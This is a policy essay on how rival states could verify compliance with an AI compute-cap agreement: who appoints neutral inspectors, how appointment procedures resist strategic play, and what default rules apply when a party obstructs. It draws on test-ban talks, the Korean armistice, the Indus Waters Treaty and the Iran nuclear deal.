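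The size of the trial matters because there are so few leading developers. Suppose auditors chosen by the company leave out 40% of violations and neutrally assigned auditors leave out 20%. With one violation in each audit, researchers would need about 80 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ten developers audited once a year would take 16 years to provide 160 audits. Audits of simulated records and smaller companies could reach that number much sooner. The same 160 audits could also test changes to payment and back-checks, with 20 audits for each combination, as long as the effect of each of the three changes did not depend strongly on the other two.

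The auditors would need real money at stake, including the prospect of more work from the company, or the trial would have the same weakness as a survey. Researchers should also ask them in confidence what they found, to distinguish auditors who missed a violation and need better tools or training from those who found it but left it out of the report and need a different employer.

A and B could also test reciprocal inspection by giving the same simulated logs to A's officials, B's officials and engineers from third countries. Britain and Norway ran a similar exercise with a mock bomb. Some logs would contain no violations, so the trial could count false accusations as well as missed violations. If A's officials found the most violations but also made the most false accusations, A and B could let them conduct the search and have neutral engineers confirm the findings. If neutral engineers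 found just as many violations, A would have less reason to insist on sending its own officials, and B would have less reason to fear the visit.

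## Whether parties that distrust each other can agree on who appoints

A and B can benefit from neutrally appointed inspectors only if they first agree on who appoints them. Supporters of arbitration expect them to manage this at signing, before any dispute has arisen. The United States and the Soviet Union tested a similar expectation from 1958, when they tried to design an organisation to police a ban on nuclear tests.

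### Neutral countries and neutral men

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and recommended 160 to 170 land-based posts around the world to detect nuclear explosions. On 31 October, diplomats from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a treaty. They soon accepted that it needed a control organisation but disagreed about who would work for it, as Jacobson and Stein (1966) recount in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*.

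The Western governments wanted an international technical staff of 32 at each post, with nobody from the host country. The Soviet Union wanted up to 30 specialists from the host country, watched by one or two "controllers" from the other side. The Western plan was for a permanent inspectorate whose posts alone would have employed more than twice as many people as the UN Secretariat. The Soviet plan was closer to reciprocal inspection. Moscow had some reason to distrust international staffs. According to Jacobson and Stein, the United States and Britain could usually command a majority in the UN's early years, and UN bodies often acted against Soviet wishes.

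Both sides accepted a governing commission of seven countries, with the three nuclear powers as permanent members. The West wanted to give the other four seats to one Western ally, one Soviet ally and two neutrals, so that it would have three votes and the Soviet Union two. The Soviet Union wanted one Western ally, two Soviet allies and one neutral, which would have given each side three votes and let the neutral decide every vote that split along Cold War lines. But the Soviet Union did not want to depend on the neutral, and demanded that all major decisions have the consent of all three nuclear powers.

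By March 1959 the Western governments had agreed to let the Soviet Union use this veto on a few matters, including the appointment of the administrator who would run the organisation. They refused to extend it to inspections or findings of a violation. A and B could use the same compromise for an appointing authority.

After the Geneva talks resumed in March 1961, the Soviet Union withdrew its approval of a single neutral administrator, according to The Press' *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961), an editorial in a New Zealand newspaper. It now wanted three administrators, one from the Communist countries, one from the West and one from the uncommitted countries, each with a veto. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected to a single administrator because, as he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann on 10 April, "while there are neutral countries there are no neutral men". His plan moved the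 veto from the administrator's appointment to everything the administrators did. Likewise, an appointing authority would be no better than a joint commission if B could veto each of its choices.

Khrushchev's demand may have been sincere, though American officials suspected a delaying tactic. Time's *The Three Horses* traces it to the Congo crisis of 1960, when Khrushchev believed that UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had manoeuvred the Soviet Union out of the country. He first proposed a team of three for the UN itself, and later told President John F. Kennedy that the idea was "not negotiable". The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks quotes an April 1961 memorandum by John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, who thought Soviet negotiators were trying to avoid a prompt agreement.

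The Soviet objection seems to have been partly to Hammarskjöld himself. He died in a plane crash in September 1961, and within two months the Soviet Union accepted a single successor, U Thant of Burma. An appointing authority that A and B both accept today may likewise become unacceptable to one of them later. They could let either side ask for a replacement once every few years, but never while a dispute is open.

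The test-ban treaty might have failed even with a better choice of administrator. Khrushchev gave Lippmann two other reasons for pessimism: the French nuclear programme and the American demand for about 20 inspections a year, which he considered a cover for spying.

In April 1962, eight non-aligned countries, including India, Sweden and Mexico, proposed a smaller role for outsiders. National observatories would do most of the measuring. A commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would study the data and report on suspicious events. The parties would have to give the commission the facts about such an event and could invite it to visit the site. The United States and the Soviet Union both agreed to discuss the plan, but the Soviet Union took "invite" to mean that a state could decline, and the United States wanted visits to be compulsory. The commission was easier to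 accept because the plan left open whether a state could refuse it access to a site.

The three governments finally signed a treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, and it had no inspectors. The parties had failed to agree on who would inspect, so they limited the treaty to what they could check themselves. Each side could detect most of the banned tests with its own instruments, as Senator Albert Gore had argued in November 1958 when he proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone.

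A and B have less room to do this, because they can't tell training from serving users by power readings. They could limit something visible from outside, such as the size of data centres, but that would restrict ordinary services as much as dangerous training.

### Two commissions in Korea

The Korean armistice of July 1953 created two bodies made up of neutral nations, and only one had a way to break a tie. The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose forces had not fought in Korea, so a close ally of either side could qualify.

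The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was supposed to check that neither side brought in reinforcements or new kinds of weapons. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The four members often split two against two over inspections in the North. In 1956 the UN Command made the inspection teams leave the South, which ended inspections on both sides. The next year it renounced the ban on new weapons, and the commission still exists but has very little to supervise.

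The Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission dealt with about 23,000 prisoners of war who did not want to go home. It had the same four members plus India, which served as chairman and umpire and supplied the guards. The commission decided by majority, so India's vote settled any tie. India displeased Washington by joining Poland and Czechoslovakia in reporting that organisations among the prisoners had kept them from choosing freely. It also handed the prisoners back to the sides that had captured them, in January 1954, which displeased Beijing and Pyongyang. But the commission finished its work within months.

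India's casting vote is only part of the explanation. The prisoner commission had a short, defined task, while the supervisory commission's work had no end date. India also had the prisoners in its custody, so its decisions did not depend on either side opening its territory. Even so, South Korea refused to let Indian troops cross its soil, so American helicopters flew them to the demilitarised zone.

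For A and B, the equivalent of custody would be a neutral country that held an encrypted copy of B's logs from before the dispute. An umpire who already had this evidence could decide the case even if B refused access.

### Five names and two ways to choose

India became umpire through negotiation, but A and B could also use a fixed procedure. Suppose they are choosing among five possible appointing authorities, a to e. A ranks them a, b, c, d, e, and B ranks them b, a, c, d, e. They disagree only about which of the top two is better.

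Under veto-rank, a common method, each side privately strikes two names from a list of five and ranks the other three, and the name with the best combined ranking wins. This works much like the UNCITRAL list procedure. If both sides are honest, both strike d and e, and a coin toss decides between a and b. But A can do better by striking b instead of d, and B can do better by striking a.

| | B strikes d and e | B strikes a and e |
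|---|---|---|
| **A strikes d and e** | a or b, by coin toss | b |
| **A strikes b and e** | a | c |

If both sides play tough by striking the other's favourite, they end up with c, although both prefer a and b to c. Each side wants to be the only one that plays tough. Suppose each side values its first to fifth choices at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the two sides choose only between these strategies. If each plays tough a third of the time, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and they get c in about one case in nine.

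In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight prove that no procedure in which both sides move at once can guarantee a good outcome when they act strategically. They consider an outcome good if no other candidate would suit both sides better and neither side gets a candidate below the middle of its ranking. They propose shortlisting, in which there are five candidates, one side names three of them, and the other side picks one of those three.

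If A goes first in the example, it lists a, d and e, and B picks a. A gets its first choice and B its second. If B goes first, it lists b, d and e, and A picks b. A coin toss can decide who goes first. Neither side has to accept worse than its third choice. Any three of the five names include at least one of the chooser's top three, and the side that writes the list can always find a name in both sides' top three.

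Rivals may rank the candidates in opposite orders, because each distrusts whoever the other likes. With five candidates, A would then list its top three, a, b and c, and B would pick c, which both rank third.

### What 158 students did

De Clippel and colleagues compared the two procedures in an experiment at New York University, in which 70 students used veto-rank and 88 used shortlisting. Each student played 40 rounds with changing partners. The five options were worth between nothing and one dollar, and the rankings changed every ten rounds. The table gives the share of outcomes that failed at least one of the two tests of a good outcome.

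| How the two rankings differed | Veto-rank | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposite | 27% | 18% |
| Only the top two swapped, as in the example | 9% | 3% |
| Top three reversed, with the same second choice | 12% | 11% |
| A more complicated mixture | 21% | 10% |

Only 26% to 50% of the students using veto-rank struck and ranked names honestly, depending on the rankings. Experience did not fix the problem in the example above. Under veto-rank, poor outcomes were twice as common among students who faced those rankings late in the session (12%) as among those who faced them early (6%). Under shortlisting, the rate stayed at 3%.

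The result is less favourable to shortlisting when the rankings are exactly opposite, which may be the case closest to A and B. Students who faced those rankings late in the experiment had poor outcomes 11% of the time under veto-rank and 13% under shortlisting. Experienced diplomats with opposed interests might therefore do about equally well under either procedure.

Shortlisting also provoked some retaliation. When both students had the same second choice and the first mover left it off the list, some second movers gave up money to punish this apparent greed by picking an option that was bad for both. Many first movers seem to have expected this, since 42% included the shared second choice. A government might well react the same way to a greedy shortlist, so A would be wise to include any candidate that both sides find tolerable.

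Some evidence suggests that professionals act strategically too. De Clippel and colleagues examined labour disputes in New Jersey and found 249 instances in which an employer had the same two arbitrators on its list in two cases, without having had either one in between. The employer reversed its ranking of the two in about a third of these instances. Some employers may have had honest reasons, such as a different kind of dispute.

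The students also knew each other's rankings and received the list from the researchers, two advantages that A and B would lack. If B believes that all five names favour A, neither procedure will help.

### Whom each side would believe

Some scholars doubt that the parties should look for someone neutral. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a party will believe a mediator's unwelcome advice only if the mediator is on its side.

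Suppose a mediator warns A that B will leave the agreement if A insists on a visit. A mediator who cares only about saving the agreement would say this even if it were false, because it might persuade A to back down. So A has little reason to believe it. But a mediator who also wants the visit to happen would give the warning only if B seemed likely to leave.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but he sympathised with Britain, and they did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms. Russia was friendly to Serbia, so its warning of a ground invasion was credible. Two cases can't prove the theory, especially as NATO had been bombing Serbia for months by the time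 Chernomyrdin arrived.

A longer draft, Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2002), sets limits on the argument. The mediator must not be too biased, since a zealous friend of A would tell A to press on even if B was about to leave. Neutral mediators may also tell the truth to protect their reputation, or when they are experts on a question both sides are uncertain about. Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006) finds that mediators are ineffective at building trust if they are biased towards one side or want only cooperation. In a single encounter, the mediator must care about the issue but hold a moderate position.

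Inspection differs from Kydd's first model because an inspector reports what happened, not how far B is willing to go. But an inspector's bias still affects what A can learn from a report. In an invented example, A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is cheating. A neutral inspector who badly wants the agreement to survive never accuses an innocent state but clears a guilty state half the time. An inspector who favours A clears a guilty state only 5% of the time but accuses an innocent state 20% of the time.

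| Chance that B is cheating | Neutral inspector | Inspector who favours A |
|---|---|---|
| After a report that clears B | 11% | 1.5% |
| After a report that accuses B | 100% | 54% |

A learns more from a friend's reassurance than from a neutral party's, but an accusation carries more weight when a neutral party makes it. This is another reason to let A's officials search and have neutral engineers confirm what they find.

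Kydd's argument matters less for choosing a designator, who only picks people and does not have to persuade anyone of a fact. But the 2002 draft explains why a state might accept an outsider it dislikes. If others conclude from a refusal that the state has something to hide, refusing may hurt it more than accepting. Kydd notes that they could also see a refusal as a sign of strength. Great powers refuse outsiders so often that others might learn little from B's refusal, unless B had already agreed to the procedure.

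### Candidates for an AI agreement

Published AI proposals offer little help in finding a designator. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, has proposed a US-China dialogue on AI, in a plan he says he created with the help of Astra, an AI model. The dialogue would meet four times a year in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, but hosting a meeting requires much less trust than choosing an inspector. The assessments below are inferences from how the candidates have fared in other disputes, and they assume that A and B are the United States and China.

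| Candidate | Ties to the two rivals | Expertise | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | Needs the consent of both to take office | Diplomacy | High |
| PCA Secretary-General | Both countries are members | Appointing arbitrators | Moderate |
| Switzerland | Trades with both, politically closer to the West | Diplomacy, with strong technical universities | High |
| Singapore | Close to both | Diplomacy and AI policy | High |
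| Scientific panel | Varies with its members | AI | Spread over many people |
| Draw by lot | None | None | None, if the draw is honest |

The UN Secretary-General needs the support of the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. China blocked a third term for Kurt Waldheim in 1981, and the United States blocked a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996. A Secretary-General who hoped to stay in office would hesitate to make an appointment that angered either country. President Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation" makes it even harder to persuade Washington to accept the Secretary-General as the appointer.

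The Secretary-General of the PCA has more relevant experience and attracts less attention. But China may object that the PCA provided the registry for the South China Sea arbitration, although it did not choose the arbitrators. China could also object that the current Secretary-General, Marcin Czepelak, is from Poland, an American ally.

Switzerland has long experience as a go-between, but its reputation for neutrality has limits. It adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Russia then refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. Switzerland is also vulnerable to economic pressure. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, then agreed that November to cut it to 15%.

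Singapore gets on well with both governments and knows more about AI policy than most small states. However, it gives the US Navy access to a base, and it depends on trade with China. It is also a hub for the chip trade, so a dispute about hidden chips could involve its own companies. In 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

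A scientific panel would understand inspectors' work, and a rival would find it harder to pressure 15 people than one. But many AI scientists have worked for companies in one of the two countries or hope for funding from them. A large panel could also take weeks to agree on whom to appoint.

Drawing lots is the only way to appoint an inspector that leaves no appointer to bribe or threaten. Both sides must find the people on the list tolerable, because a fair draw from a bad list still gives bad results. If four of 12 names lean towards A, four towards B and four towards neither, a simple draw would give B an inspector who leans towards A a third of the time. If each side may first strike four names, both can remove those who lean towards the other side, leaving the four neutral names for the draw.

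A and B could run the draw without trusting each other or a third party. With four names left, each secretly picks a number from 1 to 4 and sends the other a cryptographic commitment to it, mixed with random text so that the other can't work out the number. They reveal their numbers and add them, subtracting 4 if the total is above 4. If A picked 3 and B picked 2, the total is 5, so the first name on the list gets the job. The result is random as long as at least one of them picked at random. If A reveals first, B could work out the result and refuse to reveal its own number if it dislikes the outcome. The agreement should therefore say that if one party doesn't reveal its number on time, the other can choose any of the four names.

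A sensible arrangement would make the selection mainly by lot and leave the PCA's Secretary-General only the minor task of keeping the list up to date and filling gaps from outside it. With so little discretion, the Secretary-General would be a less tempting target for pressure. A and B could also name substitutes in advance, as India and Pakistan did in the Indus Waters Treaty, which lists outside appointers.

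### How the two governments could test their willingness

The United States and China could find out fairly easily whether they can agree on a designator. Each would privately choose ten acceptable names from a common list of 40 people and institutions. A go-between, or a cryptographic program, would reveal only the names that both had chosen. Neither government would learn whom the other had rejected, and no candidate would be at a disadvantage because the other side had suggested them. If both governments chose at random, the chance of no match would be less than 4%, so an empty result would suggest that each was avoiding the names the other liked.

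If there was a match, the two governments could give that person or body a real but harmless appointment to make. For example, the designator could choose a laboratory to compare American and Chinese safety tests on a model that anyone can download. The laboratory would see no secrets, and the governments would promise beforehand to publish its results. There is also precedent for starting small. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary, notes that governments almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. Civil aviation and nuclear safety regimes grew out of narrow, practical steps.

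Chinese and American officials could then rehearse verification disputes. The commentary reports that a Chinese framework and a draft American bill both use computing thresholds close to 10²⁶ operations, so the officials could argue about fictional training runs without first having to write a rule. Each government would play the accuser in half of the cases. In some cases, the accused would have secret instructions to obstruct by missing deadlines, striking every name or challenging whoever was appointed. The designator would have two days to name an inspector. Observers would record how long each appointment took and whether either side rejected the result.

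Ten rehearsals would be enough to expose an unworkable procedure, but not to show that it was reliable. If all ten produced an inspector on time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 successes in a row, that upper limit would fall to about 10%.

The two governments would learn more from a small dispute that mattered to them than from a rehearsal, which cannot show what a government would do when its security was at stake. The dispute could be over whether one of them should have reported an incident through the planned hotline, for example. Each could agree beforehand to let the designator choose a fact-finder and to publish the findings even if they were embarrassing. A refusal by either government would be strong evidence against giving outsiders a larger role, while acceptance by both would be weaker evidence for it, because losing a small case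 would do a great power little harm. The next dispute they sent to the designator should therefore be one that either would mind losing.

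## What happens when a party refuses to take part

Even if A and B agree on an appointing authority when they sign, B can ignore it once A accuses B of cheating. Supporters of arbitration point to default rules, which let a procedure continue after one side stops cooperating. Sceptics reply that the procedure can finish without changing anything inside B's data centre. The evidence, none of which concerns AI, comes from a 1950 court opinion, a treaty on shared rivers and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

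### The words missing from the peace treaties

In 1947 the Allied powers signed peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, whose governments promised to respect human rights. Two years later some of the Allies, including the United States and Britain, accused all three of breaking that promise. Each treaty sent such disputes to a commission of one representative from each party and a third member from another country. The three governments denied that any dispute existed and refused to name their representatives.

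The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice. On 30 March 1950 the Court found, by 11 votes to 3, that disputes existed and that the governments of Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had to name their representatives, according to a summary of its *Advisory Opinion Concerning the Interpretation of Peace Treaties* (1950). A month later none of them had done so. In *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (Second Phase)* (1950), the Court concluded, by 11 votes to 2, that the UN Secretary-General could not appoint the third member if the governments had not named their representatives.

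The answer depended on a clause that let either party turn to the Secretary-General if the two sides failed to agree within a month "upon the appointment of the third member". The Court read this as covering only a disagreement over the third member after each side had named its own, not a party's failure to name anyone. An appointment by the Secretary-General would also have produced a commission of two, which could decide only if both members agreed, whereas the treaties provided for majority decisions by three. The Court accepted that the governments were breaking their obligations, but it saw its duty as being to interpret the treaties, "not to revise them".

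The drafters could have fixed the defect by adding "or if either party fails to appoint its own representative" after "third member", and then letting the Secretary-General make every appointment still outstanding. The Court observed that drafters seldom did this. It considered the risk of refusal small because a party normally wants its own member on the commission. But that is true only if the case will go ahead without that member, because if an empty seat stops the case, the accused party does best to leave its seat empty.

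The UNCITRAL Rules contain this cure, but they are slow, and B could obstruct in other ways, for instance by denying that a dispute exists. A clause for A and B might read:

> Each party shall name one panel member within five days of a request for a panel. If a party does not, for whatever reason, the appointing authority shall name that member within two days. The two members shall choose a presiding member within three days. If they do not, the appointing authority shall name one within two days. If the appointing authority misses a deadline, the next substitute on the agreed list shall act within one day. A party's absence, or its claim that no dispute exists, shall not stop the panel. The panel shall decide whether it has jurisdiction. If a member stays away, the others may decide without that member, and the presiding member's vote breaks a tie.

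Under this clause, A would have a panel within 12 days, or 14 if the appointing authority missed both of its deadlines. The fifth paragraph deals with the Court's point about commissions of two.

### Six officials and a lottery

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 has a different remedy for a party's refusal to take part. The World Bank brokered the treaty, which gave India three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water in three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, but the treaty limits how much water they can store. Pakistan fears that larger reservoirs would let India hold back water or release it at will.

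Each country has a commissioner, and the two form a joint commission. If they cannot settle a technical question, such as the permitted size of a reservoir, it can go to a neutral expert. If the governments cannot agree on the expert, the World Bank appoints one. Wider disputes go to a court of arbitration with seven seats. Each side names two arbitrators, and the other three members, called umpires, are a chairman, an engineer and an expert in international law, as SCC Online explains.

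If the governments cannot agree on the umpires, outsiders choose them. The treaty lists two possible appointers for each post, and the governments draw lots to decide between them. The UN Secretary-General or the president of the World Bank chooses the chairman, the head of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or of Imperial College London chooses the engineer, and the Chief Justice of the United States or the Lord Chief Justice of England chooses the lawyer.

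A party can't stop the court from forming by refusing to name arbitrators, because the umpires sit with whichever arbitrators the parties have appointed. Leaving the absent party's seats empty respects its refusal, but it means the other side has two appointees on the court and the absent party has none. Since arbitrators tend to favour the side that chose them, A and B would probably get a fairer panel by letting the appointing authority fill the empty seat.

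India did take part in an earlier case over its Kishenganga plant, in which the court ordered it in September 2011 to halt some of the construction temporarily and gave its final decision in December 2013. The summary in *Award in the Arbitration regarding the Indus Waters Kishenganga* (2013) shows that it was enough for the halt to preserve the court's ability to give a meaningful award later, and that Pakistan did not have to prove urgency or irreparable harm. A and B could adopt the same test, which A would find much easier to meet than the PCA's test for emergency orders.

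### The appointer that paused

In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a second court of arbitration, over the designs of two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. India asked for a neutral expert on the same plants. The World Bank had a role in both appointments and feared that the two bodies would contradict each other, so it paused both processes that December.

The pause lasted almost six years. In October 2022 the Bank appointed both a neutral expert and the chairman of a court, although it still thought that running the two procedures together posed "practical and legal challenges" (Khan 2026, *The river in between*). The Bank's caution was understandable, but Pakistan had no practical way to make it act sooner. A default rule must therefore also cover an appointer who does nothing, as the third paragraph of the clause above is meant to do. The agreement should also specify which procedure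 goes first when the parties ask for different ones.

India has boycotted the court from the beginning. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) sets out an argument for India's position, which is that Pakistan skipped a step before going to the court. On this reading, one commissioner alone can send a technical difference to a neutral expert, but the difference becomes a dispute for the court only if both commissioners agree or the expert considers it one. The court unanimously rejected India's objections in 2023 and held that it had jurisdiction.

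India did cooperate with the neutral expert. In June 2024 it hosted the expert and a Pakistani delegation in Jammu and Kashmir for visits to the disputed projects. India had requested this procedure itself, and the expert's questions were narrow and technical. B might likewise admit an engineer to count operations while refusing to appear before a panel that could rule on everything else.

### Awards without India

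After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India blamed Pakistan and put the treaty "in abeyance", a term the treaty does not use. The court ruled that June that this did not end its jurisdiction. It issued an award interpreting the treaty's design rules on 8 August 2025 and a ruling on reservoir storage on 15 May 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026).

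A court that hears only one side can easily be misled. The Indus court sent India all the papers and pieced together India's views from earlier cases and letters between the governments. It also questioned Pakistan and asked it for historical evidence, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which provides its secretariat. An AI panel could do the same if B refused to take part, but it would have less evidence to use. The Indus court could draw on decades of records about rivers and dams, while most of the evidence about B's training run would be on B's own chips.

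On 31 August 2026 the court ruled that the treaty remained in force and that India could not suspend it alone. It also limited work on part of Ratle's dam wall until 90 days after the neutral expert decides whether the plant's design is legal. That decision is due by July 2027 (Ranjan, *India and Pakistan’s water treaty was active for more than six decades*). India must also report any change in the construction schedule (Ziegler, 2026, *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement*).

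India rejected the ruling at once and said the treaty remained in abeyance, according to News On AIR's *New Delhi rejects Court of Arbitration award on Indus Water Treaty* (2026). It has used the freedom it claims from the treaty mainly to flush sediment from existing dams and revive shelved projects. Outlook India's *India-Pakistan Water Row* reports that India can't yet store or divert water on a large scale. Pakistan sent the ruling to the UN Security Council in a letter, which India dismissed in September.

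The default rule therefore worked, because a court exists and has answered the legal questions. Pakistan can use the answers to seek support abroad, as the Philippines did after the South China Sea arbitration. But Pakistan waited ten years from its request to the order on Ratle, and there is no sign yet that India will obey it. The final phase alone took four months from the end of the hearing, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026) dates to 28 April. At that pace, B would complete four of its 29-day runs before a ruling.

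### Iran's 24 days

The 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its drafters expected disputes over access and put a deadline on nearly every step. The deal had eight participants: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. They sat on a Joint Commission that normally decided by consensus, but not on access to suspicious sites, according to rules published by EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

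An annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) sets out a procedure for resolving disputes over IAEA access to undeclared sites in Iran. If the IAEA suspected nuclear work at such a site, it first asked Iran to explain. If the explanation did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing. Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern. If the two had not settled the matter within 14 days of the written request, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on a solution, which needed the votes of at least five of its eight members. Iran then had three days to carry it out.

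The five Western members could thus outvote Iran, Russia and China together, and Iran could not veto inspections of its own sites. The rule had two weaknesses. The 24 days did not include the IAEA's initial request for an explanation, which had no deadline. The Western majority also depended on the United States staying in the deal. After it left in 2018, the four remaining Western members would have needed a vote from Russia or China to reach five. A and B should therefore state what happens to a voting rule when a member leaves.

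The IAEA appears never to have taken this procedure to a vote, so its record can't show whether Iran would have opened a site on day 24.

### Penalties that return by themselves

If Iran had refused, the other participants could have used a longer procedure meant for serious violations of any kind. A complaint went to the Joint Commission for 15 days and then, if necessary, to foreign ministers for another 15. Either side could also ask for a non-binding opinion from an advisory board of three, after which the commission had five more days. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* puts the total at 35 days.

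The advisory board had the same defect as the commissions of 1947. Each side would appoint one member, but the text named nobody to choose the independent third member or to fill a seat that one side left empty. The defect mattered little this time, because the time limit kept running whether or not the board met.

Under the Iran nuclear deal, a participant that remained dissatisfied could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions. If it adopted none, all the earlier UN sanctions came back into force at midnight after the thirtieth day. A veto could only block the continuation of relief, so Russia and China could not use theirs to protect Iran. Inaction also works against the accused under the chemical weapons treaty, where an inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's council votes within 12 hours to stop it, but the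 result is an inspection rather than a penalty.

The accuser could also stop the 30-day countdown by telling the Council that the problem was resolved, so a concession from Iran within that time could still prevent the penalty.

### The dispute of 2025

The United States tried to start the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the 2015 nuclear deal. Most Security Council members thought it no longer had the right to do so, and the Council took no action.

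Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, and Iran had since kept inspectors away from them. The three governments offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but the Europeans did not think this was enough. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

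Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own promises to Iran and had not completed the earlier steps of the dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020. On 18 October 2025, when the 2015 resolution was due to expire, Iran, Russia and China declared that it had lapsed with all its restrictions. Under its terms, it would not lapse if sanctions had already returned, so this argument also depended on whether the Europeans had properly begun the process of restoring sanctions. Nobody had the authority to settle this in a way both sides would accept. A and B could avoid the problem by having their neutral designator certify within a day that a notice is valid.

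The penalty did not bring the inspectors back. Iran treated the Cairo agreement as void once the sanctions returned, and formally ended it that November. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. By mid-November inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb.

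The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that granting access was Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the United States and the three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim for the aggressor's actions, according to Iran's state-run Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran says it will not open the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and its other conditions are met.

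Iran had closed the sites before the Europeans acted, and bombing gave it a separate reason to keep them closed, so the default rule is not to blame for the closures. But the sequence does suggest that the threat of restored sanctions achieved more than the sanctions themselves. Iran made its one written concession before the deadline passed. Afterwards it had less to lose by refusing, and it had warned in 2015 that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop honouring the deal. A and B would do better with penalties that increase in steps and end as soon as inspectors get access.

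### B's data centre, day by day

Suppose A and B copy both of Iran's procedures. A commission of two would deadlock, so they add six other governments. B starts an illegal run, and A notices and requests access seven days later. The table compares this with faster rules that include the clause above.

| Days since A's request | Day of B's run | Iran's procedures | Faster rules |
|---|---|---|---|
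| 0 | 7 | A requests access | A requests access and a panel, and B must keep its logs |
| 2 | 9 | Talks | B's silence counts as consent |
| 3 | 10 | Talks | Inspectors arrive, and B turns them away |
| 4 | 11 | Talks | The neutral designator certifies the refusal, and B must now prove its compliance |
| 7 | 14 | Talks | The first agreed penalty takes effect |
| 12 | 19 | Talks | The panel exists and can lift or increase the penalty |
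| 14 | 21 | The commission takes over | Panel at work |
| 21 | 28 | The commission votes for access | Panel at work |
| 22 | 29 | **The run reaches the cap** | **The run reaches the cap if B has ignored everything** |
| 24 | 31 | B must open the site but refuses, and A files a complaint | |
| 59 | 66 | A notifies the Security Council | |
| 89 | 96 | Penalties take effect | |

Under Iran's procedures, B has to open the site two days after its run reaches the cap, and it has time to complete three runs before it faces a penalty. If A had noticed on the first day, access would have been due five days before the run reached the cap. Under the faster rules, A has a certified refusal on day 11 of the run, and B is under pressure for the 15 days between the first penalty and the cap.

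Some large training runs take longer than B's. Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,384 chips. At the speed assumed for B's chips, that is about 67 days. According to unofficial reports, OpenAI's GPT-4 took around three months to train. Developers have published little about more recent runs, so two to four months is only a rough guess for 2026. A run of that length would easily outlast Iran's 24 days, but the 89 days before a penalty would cover most or all of it.

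A fixed deadline would soon be out of date, because bigger data centres reach the same cap sooner. A site with ten times as many chips as B's would need less than three days. A and B could instead set each site's deadline at a tenth of the time it needs to reach the cap. That gives about three days for B's site but seven hours for the larger one, which is too short for any team to get there. Sites of that size would need permanent inspectors or equipment already in place, with default rules for what happens when B expels the inspectors or disconnects the equipment.

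### What a default rule can do at a locked gate

A government can keep inspectors out of a building even after a deadline passes. The Indus court can't stop India from building the Ratle dam, and the Security Council's sanctions did not get inspectors into Iran's bombed sites. A default rule, which sets what happens when one party refuses to take part, can still leave the other party better off than it would be without the rule.

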